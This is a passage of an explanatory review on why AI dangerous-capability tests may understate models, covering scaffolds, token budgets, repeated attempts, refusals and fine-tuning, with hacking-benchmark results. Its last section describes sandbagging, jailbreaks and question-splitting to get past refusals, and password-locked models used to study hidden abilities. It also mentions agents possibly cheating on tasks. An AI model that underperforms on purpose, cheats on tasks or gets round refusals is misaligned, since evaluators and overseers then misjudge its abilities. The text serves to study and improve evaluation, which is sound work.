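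METR lists reasons why its estimates could be too high. It picked tasks of suitable difficulty for these models, and included some groups of tasks only after seeing that a related model could solve some of them, which tends to exaggerate differences between versions. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so more work on them might have raised the 5% starting score and made the rise to 30% smaller.

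The estimates may also be too low. Few of the tasks tested dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had probably focused GPT-4's training more on ordinary work, which could leave more room for improvement on the abilities that matter for safety. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, without access to the weights, and it skipped some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations of the tasks.

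Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, which helps to reconcile METR's findings with Palisade's. It seems easier to hurt a model's performance with a poor scaffold than to improve it much beyond what a decent one achieves.

### Measuring the gain in training compute

It is hard to say whether eight points on METR's tasks is more or less than 36 extra tasks on InterCode-CTF. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the amount of extra training computation, or compute, that would have had the same effect. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and the same model with a better prompt or tool scores p\*. Let C′ be the compute needed to train a model that scores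 p\* without the enhancement. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes examples of problems solved step by step, can improve results more than a much larger model does. On a set of school mathematics problems, it improved the score of Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, and Google trained both models on 780 billion tokens, so the larger one used about 540 / 62, or 9, times as much compute. The better prompt therefore improved results at least as much as nine times the training compute did, though it made each answer up to ten times as expensive to produce.

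Davidson and colleagues applied this method to published results for a range of enhancements. Most had a gain above 5 and some above 20, and any fine-tuning they required usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. One scaffold that searches through many possible solutions let GPT-3.5 outscore GPT-4 on a programming test. Davidson and colleagues estimated its gain at above 10, but it raised the computing cost per problem about 80-fold.

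Such large multiples can overstate how much a technique helps. Google had trained the largest PaLM model on too little data for its size, so the comparison exaggerates the prompt's benefit, and gains were smaller on newer models. Researchers also tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their technique works best. If extra training barely improves scores on a benchmark, even a modest improvement translates into an enormous multiple. One estimate for a mathematics test was 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues themselves found implausible.

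The unit is least useful for scaffolds that give a model tools, which matter most in hazard tests. A model without tools can't run a command, however much compute went into training it, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two scaffolds instead, but they found little data for this.

As the modest-gap view would predict, some of the gains they counted have probably disappeared too, because developers now train many models to reason step by step before answering.

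### The same model on two harnesses

A result from September 2026 shows that a thoroughly trained model can still depend heavily on its scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is not a hazard test but a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out by playing. Its score reflects how few actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds and published both results on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

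The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long.

The headline scores come from different reasoning settings. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, a difference of about 36 points. With reasoning turned off, the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so greater spending doesn't explain the gap.

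Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism for another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

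Training can also make a model depend on a particular kind of scaffold, which complicates the case for a modest gap. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes this reasoning makes them work in conditions they weren't trained for.

ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it can then compare models from different companies under identical conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including one of TNW's own, misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

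A neutral test setup is the wrong choice for showing that a model can't do something if the setup leaves out features that ordinary customers have. An attacker who builds on the developer's own service can keep the model's reasoning by using the recommended settings.

### Scaffolds in recent tests of hacking and autonomy

An obvious alternative to a tester's scaffold is the developer's own coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which each company adapts to its models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. For these measurements, METR mostly uses two general scaffolds. One runs the model in a plain loop, and the other, Triframe, has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out.

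Critics suspected that these scaffolds held models back, so METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared them with the companies' agents. METR resampled its results many times. With Anthropic's Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the plain loop in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

Companies design these agents to work alongside a person, which may explain part of the result. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR thinks small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could moderately improve their performance. When METR quadrupled the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the time horizon barely changed.

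Results from a hacking benchmark are less reassuring. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can exploit known flaws in the kernel, the core of an operating system. They ran Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenCode, with the same tools and the same cap on tool calls. Each agent attempted 45 tasks twice, once with only a description of the flaw and its fix, and once with a sample program that triggers the flaw. Sonnet succeeded in 31 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 20 of 90 in OpenCode.

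Most of this difference came from nine tasks that required the model to find the kernel's hidden location in memory. Sonnet succeeded in 8 of 18 attempts at these in Claude Code and in none of 18 in OpenCode. Testers who used only OpenCode might have reported that the model lacked this ability. On the Windows tasks, OpenCode did slightly better, with six successes to Claude Code's five. Each combination had a single run, and chance matters at this scale. When Jang and colleagues ran the Linux tasks five times with GPT-5.4 in Codex, it solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 each time.

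In other work, the choice of model mattered far more than the scaffold. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with up to 300 turns for each. In a plain scaffold, none of the publicly available models managed to run code of its own choosing. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw in OpenAI's own agent, but it had already come close on that flaw in the plain scaffold. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, did so on 18 flaws in the plain scaffold.

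Differences between scaffolds' scores can also reflect differences in their budgets. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) tested a mid-strength model from Alias Robotics, the company most of them work for, on 33 hacking challenges. The model solved between 7 and 15, depending on which of five scaffolds it used. The scaffold with the lowest score was limited to $10 and 100 turns per run, and it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the gap was due to that limit. Four of the scaffolds together solved 17 challenges, but combining their results gave the model four attempts at each one.

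The evidence is mixed on whether better models are less sensitive to scaffolds. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gathers results on software repair, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. The later Opus 4 and 4.5 models scored from 73.2% to 77.6%, but they were tested with fewer scaffolds and had less room to improve. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison on general assistant tasks, Starace predicted in advance that stronger models would be less sensitive. Scores for an Opus model differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds, and on the harder questions Anthropic's strongest model gained the most from a structured scaffold.

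Developers still publish hazard assessments that use only simple tools. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which tests a coding model against Meta's risk thresholds, acknowledges that its hacking tests gave the model only Bash and Python to run commands and may have underestimated it. Simple tools don't necessarily make a test weak, since Palisade reached 95% without a text editor. The assessment would be more convincing if it also reported results from a second scaffold for comparison.

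### When the gap is large, and how to find out

The largest gaps appear where the weaker set-up took away something the task required. Meta's prompt didn't let the model try its answer, the original InterCode design stopped runs before the model could submit, and ARC Prize's Standard harness discarded the model's reasoning. Removing such an obstacle can change a score completely and usually takes little effort. Testers can find many of these obstacles by reading failed runs and trying the developer's own agent alongside theirs.

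Better prompts and tools have mostly produced small gains where the starting scaffold already gave the model a working command line, a usable record and enough turns. METR's additions in 2024 fit this pattern, as do its later results with Claude Code and Codex. The kernel tasks are an exception, because OpenCode was a working agent that solved other tasks with the same model. A competent scaffold therefore makes a large gap between test results and the model's ability less likely, but does not rule one out for a particular skill.

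A decisive experiment would have a skilled team try to raise models' scores on a test for dangerous capabilities. The team would spend a couple of months building a scaffold on practice tasks, then run it on tasks the team hadn't seen. The same models would also attempt those tasks in a plain loop and in their developers' own agents, with the same token budget and number of attempts in each setup. Including a model from a year earlier would show whether the gap between the team's scaffold and the other setups is shrinking.

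The experiment would need many more runs than most of these comparisons had. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold changed one model's score by up to four tasks out of 15 in a simulated customer-service test, while random variation was about two tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 40% to 50%, testers would need roughly 385 attempts with each scaffold, or about eight attempts at each of 48 tasks.

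If a team that included professional hackers built agents that scored only a few points higher than the developers' own, that would strongly support the view that tests understate models' abilities only modestly on that kind of task. A small gain by an inexperienced team could just mean that the team had missed what a real attacker would find.

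## How much larger token budgets and more attempts change the result

Even with a good scaffold, a model can fail a test because the testers end each run too early or make too few runs. Allowing longer runs or more attempts helps much more on some tasks than on others. In one set of experiments, a larger allowance added about 12 percentage points to scores on difficult mathematics and almost nothing on medical questions.

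### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Models need more tokens for longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time a skilled person needs for each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 AISI hacking exercises with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens, a ten-hour task would take between about 10 and 20 million. A cap of 5 million tokens would allow a full attempt at the first task but stop the second partway, however good the model is.

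For each task, AISI counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens, so runs that wasted tokens can't explain the pattern. But individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and AISI has checked it only for hacking and software tasks.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a bigger job takes more work, for a model as for a person. Redwood Research expects a model's compute use to rise in proportion to the length of the task until the model nears the limit of its ability. After that, each further improvement takes more compute than the last.

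Supporters of the modest-gap view doubt that results obtained with extreme effort show much about ordinary danger. Using 50 million tokens might count as extreme effort on a task that takes a person an hour, but it may just be what the model needs to finish a task that takes a person a day or more.

### Ability as a curve

Instead of recording only whether an attempt succeeded, testers can record how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues turn these records into a curve. Let sᵢ be the score credited to attempt i (1 for a success, 0 for a failure, or the best partial mark on a test that gives them), and let κᵢ be the number of tokens used when the attempt first reached that score. Then

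Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the model's score at budget t is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all attempts.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. One succeeds after 2 million tokens, one after 6 million and one after 30 million, and two never succeed. The success rate is 20% with a budget of 2 million tokens per attempt, 40% with 6 million and 60% with 30 million. Testers who capped each attempt at 10 million tokens would report 40%.

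To judge whether the curve is still rising when the test ends, McFadyen and colleagues measure its growth over the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2.

Dividing the gain from doubling the token budget by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301) converts it to percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. For example, a model whose score rises from 50% at 25 million tokens to 53% at 50 million gains about 10 points per tenfold increase. The paper calls anything below 1 point weak growth.

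With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, a curve can exceed that threshold with only two late successes out of 355 attempts. The curve also can't fall, because successes stay counted. "Still rising" can therefore mean rising very slowly, and the size of the growth is more informative than whether it passes the threshold.

Reading a whole curve from long runs also assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller limit, as METR (2026) points out in a note on metrics of model ability. A model that knows it has only 2 million tokens might take a shortcut that it wouldn't take with 50 million. If so, scoring long runs as if they had stopped early makes the small-budget scores too low and exaggerates the benefit of a larger budget. METR considers the size of this effect unclear.

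### Results on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted five benchmarks that didn't involve hacking. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in five of those attempts it learned whether each answer it submitted was right. All the models used the same simple scaffold, which replaced the older parts of a run with a summary once the record passed 130,000 tokens. The data for the two hacking benchmarks came from earlier AISI runs, with ten models on one and five on the other.

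They then compared scores at a typical published budget with those at their own, much larger cap. FrontierMath consists of expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of specialist questions from many fields. TerminalBench tests work at a computer's command line, SWE-Bench Pro tests changes to real software, and HealthBench tests answers to medical queries. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, puts the gains in the same unit.

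| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the experiment | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

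TerminalBench shows only a small raw gain, but its budget grew by only 37%. Relative to its size, that increase helped almost as much as the tenfold increase did on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the cap. Nearly doubling the budget raised scores very little on SWE-Bench Pro, and making it 625 times as large had almost no effect on HealthBench.

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because the experiment used only 12 FrontierMath problems and the gains differed widely between models. With so few problems, a gain of 12 percentage points means solving between one and two more.

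AISI's July post reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues found small gains. The results differ because AISI measured from 1 million tokens to 10 million, while McFadyen and colleagues started from the top of the range that other testers use. TerminalBench sets a time limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. In tokens, that range is about 0.9 million to 7.3 million. Most of the improvement happens within it, so a tester misses much of the improvement by using the short limits but little by using the longest.

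Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. A token cap that was high enough for last year's model can therefore be too low for this year's. McFadyen and colleagues traced most of the progress between generations to models solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Reductions in token use were less regular.

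### Software tasks that stop improving

METR's results suggest that larger token budgets matter less for software tasks. Opus 4.5's performance in Claude Code hadn't clearly leveled off at 8 million tokens, yet quadrupling the budget barely improved it. Performance that is still rising at the token limit may therefore not improve much with a larger budget.

In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains after the first 5 million. Some models' scores jumped at the end of their budgets, but METR attributes this to the scaffold, which prompts a model to submit its work when its tokens are about to run out. METR thought the models were unlikely to benefit from more tokens on these tasks.

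The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also reports diminishing returns, with performance reaching a plateau for models from every release period it covers. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute in use to perform equally well, which makes extra tokens an inefficient substitute for a better model.

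The length of the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete tasks of about 2 hours and 40 minutes half the time. By AISI's rule of thumb, tasks of an hour or so take millions of tokens, so a budget of 5 million covers much of what the model could do. Longer software projects give a different result. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens and made progress that earlier models couldn't, on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

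### What larger budgets reveal in hacking tests

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, another organisation that tests models for hacking ability, reran parts of their private test suites with unusually high limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models improved, but newer ones improved more.

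In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At 100 million tokens the model would reach roughly 35%, but reaching 50% would take about 650 million. Even if the curve never flattens, each further gain of the same size takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

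AISI cautions that it ran enough attempts to show the effect but too few to estimate success rates precisely.

The results on whole practice networks follow the same pattern. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Folkerts, Payne and colleagues tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

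Better models made a bigger difference over that period than bigger budgets. With 10 million tokens, the average on the company network rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, the newest. That is nearly six times as many steps, whereas the 59% gain from a larger budget is about 1.6 times as many. On the industrial system, even the most recent models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

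In that work, the best single run completed 22 of the company network's 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other practice network in 3 of 10 attempts. These networks had no active defenders, and the attacker already had access at the start.

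AISI also tracks a time horizon for hacking at an 80% success rate. It has normally limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task so it can compare them over time, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what they can do. In its July post, AISI estimates that the best models have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, the same increase raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

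The token budget also affects how fast models appear to be improving. For models released over the preceding year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons were doubling every five months on the smaller budget, they would be doubling about every three months on the larger one. A government that follows the small-budget trend would overestimate how much time it has.

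The 14-hour estimate is rough. In May, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so 14 hours is longer than any task in the test. AISI said then that models succeeded so often without the 2.5-million-token cap that it couldn't calculate a horizon. AISI also estimates the small-budget horizons by cutting off longer runs after the fact, so METR's warning about this method applies. The true ratio between the two horizons could be well above or below seven, but the late successes show that the small budget misses some of what the models can do.

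### What a success costs

A single run at these budgets is inexpensive. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run went from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. Testing becomes expensive because reliable estimates need many tasks and several attempts at each.

Irregular proposes judging whether an attack is affordable by its cost per success:

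cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes.

If a run costs $10 and 5% of runs succeed, a success costs $200 on average. Even at this low success rate, the cost is small for a criminal who can keep trying and expects to make thousands from a break-in.

As testers raise the token budget for each run, the cost per success should fall and then rise. Almost every run on a very small budget ends before the model can finish, while much of the money spent on very large budgets goes on runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. For example, if budgets of 2, 10 and 50 million tokens cost $0.40, $2 and $10 per run, and the success rates are 0.5%, 5% and 12%, the cost per success is $80, $40 and about $83. AISI and Irregular found curves of this shape on difficult challenges, and AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget.

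That is sensible for someone who wants the lowest cost per success, but it can mean stopping too early when testing for danger. An attacker who wants to get into one particular company can't choose an easier target instead, and in the example, going from 10 million to 50 million tokens more than doubles the chance of a successful attack. Also, a task that no model solves below 10 million tokens has no cost per success at those smaller budgets, so it can't shift the lowest-cost point to a larger budget.

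### Feedback and credit for the best answer

Larger budgets help most when the model can find out whether its work succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a model gains from submitting more answers after its first. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, it was 16.0 with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to whether the model eventually succeeded.

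A fair objection is that this feedback gives a model information it wouldn't have in real use, just as nobody marks a specialist's answer to an unsettled question. The objection is much weaker for hacking, because an intruder usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked. AISI gave models the same kind of feedback in its hacking tests, telling them only whether they had completed the task. Someone developing a biological weapon might need slow and costly laboratory work to learn whether a model's advice was right, so large gains in hacking tests are a poor guide to how much extra tokens would help with biological weapons.

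The scoring rule is a separate problem because, even without feedback, an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, and a real user wouldn't know which one to use. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. Scores on HealthBench fell most because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't fall. In a small trial, another language model chose among the submissions and recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

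Research on repeated sampling quoted in METR's note similarly found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing as the number of samples increased ten-thousandfold. But where no program could check the answers, the common methods of choosing among them stopped improving after several hundred samples.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total, counting the ten as a success if any succeeded. At the largest budgets, the ten did better on average on all five benchmarks. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, where three of the newest models did better with a single long attempt. Splitting the budget helps only if each attempt still has enough tokens for the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts overtook one only when the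 total exceeded 23 million tokens.

HealthBench had the largest increase, from 50% to 78%, but part of it may come from grading errors. A language model graded the answers, and its scores often differed from those of two stronger models by more than 0.2 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors should cancel out because they go equally in both directions, but that applies to an average, not to a score that counts only the best of ten results. If the grader wrongly passes an inadequate answer 17% of the time, and its errors are independent, at least one of ten such answers passes about 84% of the time. The grader's errors tend to cluster on particular questions, which would reduce this effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, so that result is much more reliable.

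### What ten failures rule out

Suppose a model makes ten independent attempts at a hacking task and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 26%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below 26%. In general,

upper limit after n failures = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 5% |
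|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |

A model with a true success rate of 5% on a task has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. An attacker who makes 100 attempts with the same model, tools and token budget has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers who make only ten attempts can therefore report no successes on a task that a patient attacker would almost certainly complete.

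Testers need 59 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 5%. At $10 a run, that costs $590 for one task and about $42,000 for a suite of 71 tasks. A government or a large developer can afford this. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 failures in a row per task.

The same uncertainty applies to successes. When GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could have been from about 7% to 65%.

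### Where attempts stop being independent

The formula works for repeated attempts at a single task when only chance differs between runs. It fails when applied to an average over many tasks. A model that averages 5% on 20 tasks might have a 5% chance on each one, in which case 100 attempts at each would probably solve nearly all of them. Or it might always solve one task and never the other 19, in which case more attempts would add nothing.

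Extra attempts help only on tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks is 50%, its overall average is also 50%. With six attempts at each task, it would then solve about 66% of the tasks at least once, compared with about 98% if it had a 50% chance on every task.

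METR runs the model six times on each task, and six failures on one task are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%. Given a seventh or twentieth attempt, the model might solve some of the tasks in the third that it failed every time.

METR calculated the time horizon of an imaginary agent that does as well on each task as the best of all the agents it had tested. This was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR warns that the figure is biased upward, because the calculation counts whichever agent was luckiest on each task, and some of the successes may have involved cheating. The figure is far too high as a prediction of one attempt by one agent, but it is less unreasonable for an attacker who runs several models and can tell which of them succeeded.

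Attempts on a real target aren't independent. A failed break-in may alert the company, which can then close the weakness or block the attacker, so 100 attempts on one company are worth less than 100 on a practice network. But each attempt in a test starts from nothing, while a real attacker can give the model notes on what went wrong last time. An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can also spread the attempts over many targets.

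### How to recognise a true plateau

A flat curve is good evidence of a limit only if the model was still working when the curve went flat. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues capped each attempt at 10 million tokens, but they also stopped an attempt when the model submitted three equivalent answers in a row. That rule ended every attempt made without feedback before it used up its budget. The flat curve therefore shows that models soon started repeating themselves in this scaffold, but not what they would have done with 10 million tokens of useful work.

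Models also stop before their time runs out. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, a post by METR researchers on the blog joelbkr, discusses PostTrainBench, a test that gives an agent ten hours to train a small language model. Several agents stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. Testers who raised the limit to 20 hours would probably see no change and might wrongly conclude that extra time doesn't help.

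The same researchers report that on METR's RE-Bench, the score within a single attempt typically levels off, but the best score across attempts kept rising as they added more. They had expected that curve to level off too. An agent can usually see its score on these tasks, so a simple scaffold could run many short attempts and keep the best one. The researchers say METR is still unsure where the benefits of extra tokens end.

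To show that a score has truly plateaued, testers would need to raise the token budget well past the point where the curve seems to flatten, ideally by a factor of ten, and tell the model its budget. They would need to read the failed runs to check that time limits, repetition or early stopping didn't end them. They would also need to make enough separate attempts to rule out a low but useful success rate, and repeat the test in a second scaffold. If the score stayed the same throughout, it would be reasonable to treat it as close to the model's limit on those tasks with current methods.

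The level at which the curve flattens matters too. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest and newest of the five models had both levelled off. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability. The newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps, when it had little left to gain. Its flat curve gives testers almost no information about how it would do on a harder network, and they would have to build one to find out.

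## What refusals and deliberate underperformance hide, and what fine-tuning recovers

Longer runs and better tools don't help when a model declines the task. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released version scored 0 on a set of written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, because it refused to answer. OpenAI also trained a private copy to be as capable as possible in biology, and that copy beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The released version's score was therefore a poor measure of what the model knew.

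A model that can do a task may still fail it because it refuses, because its training never taught it to apply the ability to that kind of task, or because it is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). BERT's early failures on sentences with a swapped subject and object probably came from missing training. A refusal is usually obvious from the answer, but missing training and sandbagging both produce wrong answers, and it takes an experiment to tell them apart.

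*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of questions. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself, so telling a model to act as a professional French translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French dictionary is not. If a reasonable prompt would bring out the ability but the testers don't know it, the ability is hidden from them.

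### Why testers ask for a helpful-only model

Refusal training may stop a casual user, but people regularly discover jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that testers who rely on the jailbreaks they know get only a lower bound on what the model can do. An attacker can also split a harmful question into harmless-looking parts and combine the answers.

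When testers use a helpful-only model, the result no longer depends on how good they are at jailbreaking. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to stand in for what attackers might get out of o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting up their questions. Outside testers who can reach a model only through the developer's service can't make a helpful-only version themselves, so they have to ask the developer for one.

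How much removing refusals changes the score depends on the subject. On OpenAI's hacking tests, gpt-oss never refused and the ordinary version of o3 refused 0.7% of the time, so removing refusals would have made almost no difference. Refusals were also rare on most of the biology tests, which covered ordinary laboratory work. They were common only on the set of questions openly about weapons.

A helpful-only model can still score too low. The further training needed to make one might damage the model's other abilities, so testers should compare its scores on ordinary benchmarks with the original model's. OpenAI's helpful-only version of gpt-oss passed this check on graduate-level science questions while refusing almost nothing. A model might also agree to a request and then answer vaguely, which is harder to rule out because a grader will mark a vague answer as a lack of knowledge.

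Fine-tuning matters most when the weights are public or someone could steal them. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can decline to offer fine-tuning or inspect what customers train on, but someone who has the weights can train the model on anything. Yet developers of open models had often estimated the danger by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues criticise this for ignoring what attackers can do to the model afterwards. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that a risk assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning.

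Fine-tuning also helps test a model that never leaves the developer's servers, because it may reveal abilities that prompting has not. To measure how well it does this, researchers need a model with a hidden ability they already know about.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by hiding an ability behind a password. For the programming task, they started with a capable model with 7 billion parameters and trained one copy of it to write good solutions. They also took a much weaker model, with 1 billion parameters, and taught it to imitate the strong copy, since otherwise it often made no real attempt at the task. Then they trained a fresh copy of the capable model on two kinds of example:

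question → an answer from the weak model

password + question + password → an answer from the strong model

The resulting model answers like the weak one unless the password appears. The researchers know the password, so they can measure the full ability directly. They then put the password aside, fine-tune the model as an auditor would, and see how much of the ability comes back. One way to express the result is

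recovery = (score after fine-tuning − score without the password) / (score with the password − score without the password).

If a model scores 10% without the password, 60% with it and 55% after fine-tuning, the training has recovered 90% of the hidden performance. Nobody can do this calculation for a model in ordinary use, because they don't know what it would score at full ability.

The experiments covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and explaining what is wrong with code. The simplest method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. On the tasks with long answers, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries much less information than a full worked solution.

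Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and training on programming helped with mathematics and vice versa, even when the researchers had locked each with a different password. This is encouraging for hazard testing, where people may have good example answers for only part of a subject. But examples from an area outside the locked tasks worked less well.

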